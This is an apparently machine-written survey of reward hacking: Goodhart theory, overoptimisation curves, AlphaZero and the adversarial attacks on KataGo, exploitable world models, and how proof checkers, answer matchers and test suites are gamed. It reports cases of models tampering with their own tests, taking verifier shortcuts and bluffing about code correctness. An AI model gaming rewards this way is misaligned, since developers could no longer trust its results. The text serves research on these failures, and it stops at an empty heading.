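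Many training recipes penalise KL divergence from the starting model to limit the damage from scoring errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, there are always policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence whose true reward is no better than the starting model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker.

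This weakness extends beyond KL. Kwa and colleagues get the same split, under slightly stronger conditions, when the system simply keeps outputs above some score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds an even worse result when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's: among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

The available evidence suggests that real reward models don't have such heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, the larger of which has 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in most tests, though one test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. The best string they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise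 the average reward by less than 0.03. However, their search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

If errors are light-tailed, the fall in gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues' best explanation is that the errors depend on quality. In their example, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer makes no errors on outputs with quality below −1 or above 1, but its errors on the mediocre outputs in between have a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for higher scores can still lower quality. Outputs that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, while those that score above 3 average only about 0.34. Excellent outputs are rare, so most of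 the scores above 3 belong to mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

A developer therefore needs to know where the errors are as well as how large they get. Limiting the reward to a fixed range, as a pass-or-fail verifier does, rules out catastrophic Goodhart but not ordinary hacking, since a wrong answer that passes still gets full reward. The limit can also discard important information, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of stock trading, where profits themselves are heavy-tailed and an agent with capped rewards would ignore the largest gains and losses.

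### The geometry of the turning point

The tails of the error distribution explain what selection finds, but not why training in a small, fully known environment also tends to go well at first and then badly. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this using the same visit counts as Skalse and colleagues.

The visit counts of all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Each reward points in one direction in this space, and training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, training a policy that starts inside the solid raises both at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face and cannot go further in that direction. It then moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy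 but may lower the true reward.

Suppose the cleaning robot's true reward is still [1, 1, 1] for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, but the proxy is now [1, 1, −0.5], perhaps because the designer penalises water use too heavily. The robot starts by cleaning each room half the time, for a true reward of 1.5. Training raises the chances of cleaning the attic and the bedroom to 1 and lowers the kitchen's to 0.25, which brings the true reward to 2.25. The attic and bedroom can't improve any further, so the only way to raise the proxy is to stop cleaning the kitchen, which lowers the true reward to 2. Cleaning the kitchen less often reduced the true reward from the start, but gains in the other two rooms outweighed that loss until they ran out.

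Karwowski and colleagues tested how often training on a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward. They trained policies in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, using proxies at various distances from the true reward, for 30,400 data points in total. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments, and did so less often when the angle between the two rewards was small.

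The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop before the first step where

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy

Distance is measured in visit counts, and length is the length of the proxy's reward vector, excluding any part that doesn't affect how the proxy ranks policies. The ratio on the left falls during training because each new face leaves less room to move in the proxy's direction. Once it falls below the limit, some true reward within the angle θ of the proxy would get worse.

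For the robot, the angle is about 55 degrees, so the limit is about 1.22. The first leg of training gains 1.5 per unit of distance and the second gains 0.5, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak of 2.25.

However, the rule can stop training too early. If the proxy is [1, 0.2, 0.2], the rewards for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen are too low but still positive, so unrestricted training would end with all three rooms clean. The rule stops training once the attic is clean, at a true reward of 2.2 instead of 3. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, it prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also gives no guarantee if the developer underestimates θ. For a language model, neither the angle nor the visit counts are easy to obtain, so the rule is more useful as an explanation than as a procedure.

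### Sudden collapse as capability rises

Gao and colleagues fitted smooth curves, so a developer who could measure the true reward from time to time would see the peak coming. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases with much less warning. Pan and colleagues varied how capable the policies were in the nine settings that Skalse and colleagues cite, mainly by making the policies' neural networks larger. More capable policies often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five settings where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly at a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions.

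The clearest case is the traffic task, where only the larger networks learned to raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramp. Smaller ones merged cars onto the motorway and slowed the other traffic a little. Their driving gave no sign that a larger network would stop merging.

In the pandemic task, the proxy counted public health and the economy but left out the political damage from restrictions. A larger network learned to impose restrictions before any visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it caused political damage.

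Other kinds of capability besides size also mattered. In the traffic task, letting the policy control acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the video game Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that underpenalised jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Greater capability sometimes raised the true reward instead. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the player's plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived longer, and they scored more points by passing more checkpoints. A wrong proxy is harmless when the strategies a stronger policy learns happen to serve the true goal.

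Karwowski and colleagues' geometry suggests why the change can be abrupt. The best policy for a given reward lies at a corner of the solid, and policies at different corners can earn almost the same proxy reward but behave very differently. A policy that becomes capable enough to reach a corner with a slightly higher proxy reward may switch to it entirely.

These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy did not overoptimise more, but differences between the settings could explain this. Each of Pan and colleagues' policies performed a single simulated task, so one new strategy could change the whole result. Gao and colleagues averaged over many different prompts, so a sudden change on a few of them would barely affect the average. Neither experiment shows what a much more capable language model would do on one important task.

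### Tests on newer models

Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 generation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. Its proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and looked for the n with the highest gold reward.

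They also supplied what the original lacked, a formula for the effect of data. In their model of the problem, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons tell the developer which answers are better. The gain in true reward over the starting policy is then at most

σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, KL, matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gain grows with d. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others, so no method can expect to do better than the best answer among them. Past the point where KL reaches this limit, more optimisation can't help. The formula gives a ceiling and doesn't itself predict a fall.

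Because the limit on useful KL depends on the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons, adding data allows very little further optimisation. To double the useful KL, a developer has to roughly square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. Doubling it raises the highest possible gain by only about 41%.

The measurements agree with this. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A line in log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, and the square root fit clearly better only for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. However, Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. They used best-of-n and also reweighted the sampled answers to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Their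 largest n corresponds to a KL of only about 8, and their comparisons came from a model, not from people.

The rise and fall under best-of-n also has a theoretical basis. Khalaf and colleagues prove that as n grows, the true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large and the reward model is imperfect, so search is subject to the same limit as training. More cautious selection rules can avoid some of the loss, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds that they can outperform best-of-n. But even a perfect scorer has limited room for improvement, since in that paper's model the quality of the best answer grows only like √(2 log n). Going from 100 samples to 10,000 would therefore raise the best achievable quality by about 40%.

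The exact curve for reinforcement learning is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests it on methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. Quality again rose and then fell, so the problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula fit the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the data support a rise followed by a fall more strongly than they support the logarithm.

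A safe level of KL measured on one model may not carry over to another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained models of three sizes with a method that rewards varied outputs instead of closeness to the starting model. At similar KL, the model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely, while those with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not collapse. Gao and colleagues' earlier finding of nearly the same peak for two policy sizes therefore does not hold in general.

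Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of manipulating the proxy, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. The Qwen Team has since caught a coding model interfering with its own tests during training. No one has shown that a smooth curve fitted to models that only drift towards overrated answers can predict when a model will start manipulating the proxy.

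## Why did self-play and search work in board games?

DeepMind's board-game programs optimised against a learned score for millions of games and kept improving, contrary to what the results on reward models would suggest. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned without human games. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) report that it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to other games with AlphaZero, which they introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

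### The AlphaZero loop

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has up to 361 possible moves on each turn and a game can last 300 moves, so no computer can search every line of play. AlphaZero searches only a tiny fraction of these lines, guided by a neural network with two outputs. The policy output assigns a probability to each move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

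Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo as a personal project, explains the search in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch*. Before each move, the program runs hundreds or thousands of simulations, and each has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves until they lead to a position that the search has not examined yet.
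2. Add that position to the search tree, along with its possible next moves.
3. Use the network to estimate the chance of winning from there.
4. Add this estimate to the running average of every move that led there.

The most promising move in step 1 is the one with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average estimate so far, P is the probability the policy output gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of times the search has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 16 simulations from a position with three moves.

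| Move | P | n | Q | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The search tries B next. A has a better average, but the search has already looked at it 12 times.

When the simulations run out, the program turns the counts into move probabilities. If it stopped at 16, A would get 75%, B 19% and C 6%. It uses these probabilities to pick a move, then does the same for the other side with the same network. This continues until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.

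Training then adjusts both outputs. The policy output learns to match the search, so in this position it would move from 50%, 30% and 20% towards 75%, 19% and 6%. The value output learns to predict the winner from each position in the game. The next search starts from better guesses. According to DeepMind (2017), each round brings a small improvement and raises the quality of the games used in the next round.

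The search gives the network a target for every move, even in games it lost. Jang contrasts this with reinforcing the winner's moves. Suppose two equal players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 of them because of a single better move. Reinforcing everything the winner did would reinforce that move no more than the thousands that made no difference. GRPO has the same problem with language models when it gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

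### The value output is a proxy

The search can only improve on the policy if the value estimates are good. The value output is a learned stand-in for winning, much as a reward model is a learned stand-in for quality, so a search that maximises it will also find moves whose value is overestimated.

According to Jang, this can go wrong if the program always resigns once it is clearly behind, because the training data then stop including late positions and the network loses its ability to evaluate them. Bad estimates spread up the search tree, and the search may recommend worse moves than the policy output would alone. One remedy is to forbid resignation in about 10% of games. As another safeguard, the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol averaged the network's estimate with the result of a fast game played to the end from the same position. Later versions dropped this and relied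 on finished self-play games to correct the network.

Finished games are very good at correcting the network's errors. If the network overrates a kind of position, the search favours moves that lead there, the program loses, and the next update lowers the estimate. Optimisation therefore produces training data about the errors it exploits. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the proxy reward model stayed the same however much the policy changed.

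The correction also takes very little work. Go programs use the Tromp–Taylor rules, which let a computer count the final score mechanically. Human players usually stop early and agree on which stones are dead, which takes judgement.

### The precondition argument

The case for treating a robust reward as a precondition for self-play and search can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Self-play and search favour whatever scores highest, whether or not it deserves the score.
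2. A learned score overrates some outputs.
3. As optimisation gets stronger, it selects more of these overrated outputs and eventually loses true quality, unless something corrects the score.
4. In self-improving training, the selected outputs become training data for the next round, so an uncorrected error can grow.
5. Therefore, self-play and search can keep improving a system only if the score is exact, or if something the system cannot influence keeps correcting it.

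The third premise is the most doubtful. If scoring errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, stronger selection still raises true quality. Shang and colleagues also showed that some errors speed up training. The argument is a good reason to distrust long training against an uncorrected score, but it doesn't prove that every such run will fail.

The conclusion also doesn't require a proxy that is unhackable in the formal sense. AlphaZero's value output is hackable throughout training because it misjudges some positions. Training still works because the final result of each game is exact and keeps correcting the estimates.

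Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, compared the two kinds of reward in 2024. The Decoder's article *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* describes his thought experiment of training AlphaGo with RLHF. People would compare about 100,000 pairs of Go boards, and the program would learn to produce boards that the resulting reward model scored highly. Karpathy calls such a reward model a "vibe check". In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy adds that developers can't run RLHF for long before the language model learns to game the reward model.

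Karpathy's imagined reward model and AlphaGo's value output are both networks that take a board position and return a number. The reward model's labels would come from a fixed set of human impressions, while the value output's labels come from the results of as many games as the computer can play, including games by the latest version of the player.

Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale, because tasks such as summarising an article or telling a joke have no objective reward. Those two tasks still have no equivalent of winning a game, but developers have since used verifiers widely in mathematics and programming. Another of his examples, rewriting Java code in Python, can now be partly checked by running both programs on the same inputs.

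Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, asks where the improvement comes from whenever a model trains itself. AlphaZero improved by searching a perfect simulator. Go consists entirely of its possible games, so a program that computes more of them gathers new data about the game. But a language model that learns only from another model's judgements gets no new information about the world. Gwern expects it to find strange text that the judge overrates instead of becoming more capable.

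One reply is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a model could learn from its own judgements without outside data. Gwern accepts that such gains are real: a model can, for example, reason at length and then learn to reach the same answer directly. But he argues that the gains run out after a few rounds, because a model that has learned to write only answers it considers good can no longer tell which are better. Experiments with models that grade themselves have begun to test how soon this happens.

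### A correct reward and a beatable player

Go can be used to test how much a correct reward guarantees. In theory, idealised self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. To test whether real self-play had done so, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo trains in much the same way as AlphaZero.

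Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took only 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, when the adversary was ahead under the Tromp–Taylor rules. Once KataGo had a hand-written rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

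Wang and colleagues then attacked the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play far better than humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

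The adversary is otherwise a terrible Go player and loses to amateurs, but people can copy its trick. An expert player on Wang and colleagues' team learned the attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. This result contradicts Jang's statement that no human strategy seems able to beat this kind of program.

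KataGo's value output was badly wrong in these games. It typically gave KataGo a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often dropped only when the capture was one move away. More search helped somewhat, but the search used the same network to evaluate the positions it reached.

KataGo's developers gave it the right reward, but the result of a game corrects the network's evaluation only of positions that occur in games. KataGo's copies of itself evidently didn't set this trap often enough for the network to learn about it. An adversary that searches for the network's mistakes resembles a policy optimised against a frozen reward model. If a network trained on so many correctly scored games has a weakness this large, a reward model trained on 100,000 human comparisons probably does too.

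### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack had already begun. The original adversary soon stopped working, but training the adversary further restored much of its strength.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, then a new adversary trained against KataGo, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's creator had suggested that the convolutional design might explain why KataGo misjudged large rings.

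None of the three held up against newly trained adversaries.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
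| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and KataGo did not always search the same number of positions per move. The defences did make attacks require more computing power. After the arms race, for instance, a new adversary trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but 4% when it searched 4,096.

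Every adversary in the table used some version of the ring attack. The versions look similar to human players, who can easily learn to defend against all of them, but KataGo seemed to learn a defense against each one separately. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then loses a much larger battle.

Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. Self-play gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions, because its opponent has the same habits. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents or finding ways to generate attacks with less computing power, because the attacker in their arms race used 18 times as much as the defender. Nobody appears to have since published a defence that eliminates the weakness in Go programs.

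More recent work on smaller games found mistakes even without an adversary. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game in which players take bites out of a rectangular board and lose if they eat the poisoned corner. Exact solvers exist for both games, so the researchers could check every move. They examined 60 self-play games per board, in Connect Four and on two rectangular Chomp boards, and every game contained at least one mistake. In Connect Four, 78.5% of moves were optimal, while in Chomp the first move was wrong in every game.

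The reward was again correct, but it came only at the end of the game, and errors in the value estimates fed back into the search that produced the next training targets. When Kong and colleagues also trained the policy output on the solver's best moves, play became perfect in all 60 games on the larger Chomp board and in 34 of 60 on the smaller one. Play in Connect Four improved only to 84.9%. These were small training runs with three random starts each, so they don't show what a larger run could achieve.

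None of this refutes the precondition argument, which is only that a reliable reward is necessary. KataGo did become far stronger than any human in ordinary play. But a developer with a reliable reward still has to test the trained system against opponents and situations that never came up in training.

### When the model of the world is wrong

AlphaZero also has an exact simulator, so its search can compute precisely what the board will look like after any move it considers. Most real tasks have no such simulator. To plan ahead in those tasks, a system has to learn a world model, which predicts what its actions will do.

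A wrong world model can lead a planner to a bad choice even if the reward is perfect. Suppose the cleaning robot has time for one room, and a clean kitchen is worth 1 and a clean attic 0.6. Its world model predicts that the kitchen door will open 90% of the time, but the door actually opens only 40% of the time. In the model, going to the kitchen earns 0.9 on average and going to the attic earns 0.6, so the robot goes to the kitchen. The kitchen's true average is 0.4, so the attic was the better choice.

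*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a world model as exploitable if, for some pair of policies π and π′,

J_model(π) > J_model(π′) and J_real(π) < J_real(π′)

Here J_model is the average reward a policy would earn if the model were right, and J_real is the average it actually earns in the world. This is Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability, with two models of the world instead of two rewards.

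The main result also matches the one for rewards. On any set of policies that contains an open subset, a world model is exploitable unless the policies have the same ranking in the model as in reality, or all policies are equally good in either the model or reality.

Skalse and colleagues' proof does not apply here, because average reward is linear in the rewards but not in the model's predicted probabilities. The new proof uses the fact that average reward is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities. If two such functions rank policies identically in one small region, they must do so everywhere.

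The conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable proxy reward on a finite set of policies don't guarantee a useful unexploitable world model. The paper shows this with a counterexample and leaves open whether any simple conditions would guarantee one.

Like the theorem on rewards, this one counts even tiny reversals, so the paper also asks how far ahead a system can plan before the model and reality can disagree about two policies by more than some tolerance ε in both directions. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as

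planning horizon ≤ ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

The planning horizon is roughly how many steps ahead the system gives significant weight to. The model's error δ is the largest error in the probability it assigns to any outcome of a single step. If ε is 1, which is the most that one step can earn, and δ is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting δ to 0.01%, a hundredth of that, extends the safe horizon only to 101 steps, about nine times as far.

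These are worst-case limits, and learned world models can work well in practice. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learned its own model of each game and mastered Go, chess and shogi. It also kept playing real games, and the results could expose errors in its model, much as game results correct AlphaZero's value estimates.

### What Go has that open-ended language tasks lack

The rules of Go determine exactly who won, so scoring a game doesn't require the judgement of a person or a model, as scoring a summary or a piece of advice does.

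Go can also be simulated quickly, and each game ends in a final result, so a program can play a whole game in memory and get the outcome immediately. A system that gives someone career advice cannot replay that person's life a million times, and the effects of its advice may take years to appear. If it simulates the person instead, it has to use a learned world model, which brings its own problems.

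The last difference is that board games have a closed set of actions. In Go, the search can try the same few moves repeatedly, which makes its visit counts informative. Jang points out that a language model will almost never produce the same line of reasoning twice, so most counts would stay at zero or one, too low to guide the selection formula. He thinks some form of forward search may still return, especially in mathematics, where arguments branch more like a game.

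A closed set of actions also prevents tampering. KataGo can only place a stone or pass, and neither changes how the computer counts the score, whereas a coding model may be able to edit its tests. This protection depends on the rules staying fixed, however. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) finds that self-play programs for small games, including simple forms of poker, do badly when an adversary can remove some of their legal moves.

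Outside games, formal proof is the closest counterpart to Go, because a program can check each step against exact rules, even though the number of possible steps is unlimited.

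## How are tests, answer checkers and proof checkers gamed?

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. One version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and its reward came entirely from rules. Programs compared final answers with known solutions, ran code against tests and checked the format of the output. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they avoided neural reward models because a policy may hack them in large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model would take more computing power and complicate the process.

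DeepSeek did use reward models for qualities such as helpfulness in the final stage of training R1. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published that September, the researchers add that they used these models only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them risked reward hacking.

Verifiers avoid the growing errors that Gao and colleagues measured in reward models. A test suite runs the program, so polished wording doesn't affect the result, and it uses little enough compute to run on every attempt.

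But nothing corrects a fixed verifier during training, so if it accepts a wrong output once, it will normally accept that output every time. The number of wrong outputs it accepts depends on what it leaves unchecked. The table lists verifiers roughly from strictest to least strict, though a thorough test suite can be stricter than a careless answer matcher.

| Verifier | What it checks | What it leaves unchecked |
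|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Answer matcher | The final answer | The reasoning behind it |
| Test suite | A program's results on chosen inputs | Its results on all other inputs |
| Instruction checker | Features such as length, format or keywords | Whether the response answers the request |

### Proof checkers

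Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, and it rejects any step that doesn't, however convincing the step looks.

The script that turns Lean's output into a reward can still contain mistakes. Lean accepts "sorry" in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning, so a script that looks only for error messages would reward an empty proof. This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it.

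A harder problem is that Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the author forgets to require positive numbers, a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 is a counterexample, and Lean would accept a one-line disproof that doesn't disprove the real theorem. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion has a valid proof.

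A model can also game problems that ask for an answer by restating the question. Suppose the task is to find all numbers x with x² = 4, and the formal version asks for a set together with a proof that it contains exactly the solutions. The intended answer is {−2, 2}, but "the set of all x with x² = 4" is also correct and has a trivial proof.

DeepMind's AlphaProof shows where such errors matter. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's method of search and self-improvement, and learns from proofs that Lean has certified. In 2024, it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand, but a language model translated about a million problems for training.

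A mistranslated training problem probably does little harm, because AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement, and a valid proof of an unintended statement is still practice in valid reasoning. A mistranslated competition problem would have been much worse, because AlphaProof could have received credit for solving a different problem from the one in the competition.

### Answer matchers

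Answer matchers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the example of a text-comparing matcher that would reject 1/e² − 1/6 if the stored solution is (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. A language model can recognise more ways of writing the same answer, but *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* finds that most verifiers of this kind are easy to fool and that training can exploit them.

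Even a matcher that recognises every right answer doesn't check how the model reached it. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested what models do when only their answers are checked, using 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The ordinary verifier accepts any rule that gives every train in the puzzle the right label, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

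Helff and colleagues catch this by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same output again. A rule about red cars still passes, but a list of names fails. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes only the original check.

OpenAI's GPT-5 nano took shortcuts on 368 of the 1,000 puzzles, while the larger GPT-5 did so on only four. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning setting increased its number of shortcuts from 0 at the lowest setting to 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest. But on the hardest quarter of the puzzles, the share it solved with a genuine rule also rose, from 8% to 44%.

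Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR take shortcuts, since the other models they tested took none. Their comparison is weak evidence for this, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and GPT-5 nano took almost three quarters of all the shortcuts. Two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR also took none, although a later version with more RLVR took 13.

The training experiment is stronger evidence. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on these puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the renaming check. The first copy's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the ordinary verifier kept rising while its score on the renaming check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed almost no gap. These were single runs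 on one kind of puzzle, but they differed only in the verifier.

### Test suites

Even if a model doesn't tamper with its tests, a test suite can reward a wrong program that looks like an honest attempt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much damage such programs do. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, EvalPlus, generated about 100 extra tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 exercises, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward, and did five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests.

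The model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the model trained on the extra tests, but their abilities were almost the same. On 292 new exercises, which Zhang scored with extra tests, the model trained on the extra tests was 0.20 points ahead. The statistical upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance.

The extra tests caused some of the apparent errors. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward in the first version but failed the extra tests. About 48% were actually wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The others failed for reasons such as the extra tests rejecting correct code or using inputs that the exercise didn't allow. Zhang also found that about 45% of such programs from one other small model and 63% from another were wrong.

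GRPO's advantage formula helps explain why the wrong programs did so little damage. When a correct program and a wrong one in the same group both pass the tests, they get the same reward and therefore the same advantage. Training makes both more likely without favouring the wrong one. Wrong programs get all of the positive advantage only if no correct program in the group passes. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

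Zhang also found that the models made the same kinds of mistakes before training. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow over 400 training steps. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with two of the models, although the data for one of them can't rule out a moderate rise. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. The study doesn't show whether this holds for larger models or longer training.

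A developer can find many of the weak spots before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted which exercises would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier before training, which means running it on many generated outputs to see which wrong ones it accepts. It warns against verifiers that run only the visible tests or rely on whatever a program prints.

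Even a good test suite can prove only that a program is wrong, never that it is right. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies how this affects a model that must judge whether programs are correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, which the reward can check. The reward can't check the answer "correct", so the model always gets rewarded for giving it. The model can therefore bluff by calling a buggy program correct.

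Suppose a bluff pays b, a valid counterexample pays r, and the model's counterexamples are valid with probability p. Looking for a bug then pays better on average only if

p × r / b > 1

One of the coding models started with p = 0.735, so the reward for a valid counterexample had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on code, logic problems and school mathematics, where the "bluff" was to answer "I don't know". No run above the threshold ended with the model almost always bluffing. But when the reward for counterexamples was too high, with p × r / b at 3, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

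Just below the threshold, the result depends on whether the reward increases as the model improves. Bottman and Oblomkov compared a reward based on checking the model's work on logic problems with a lottery that gave the same average reward at random. At p × r / b = 0.95, all four runs with the checker first drifted towards bluffing and then recovered, while all four runs with the lottery collapsed. The checker gave more reward for better work, so the model's success rate rose until honest attempts earned more reward than bluffing.

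### Instruction checkers

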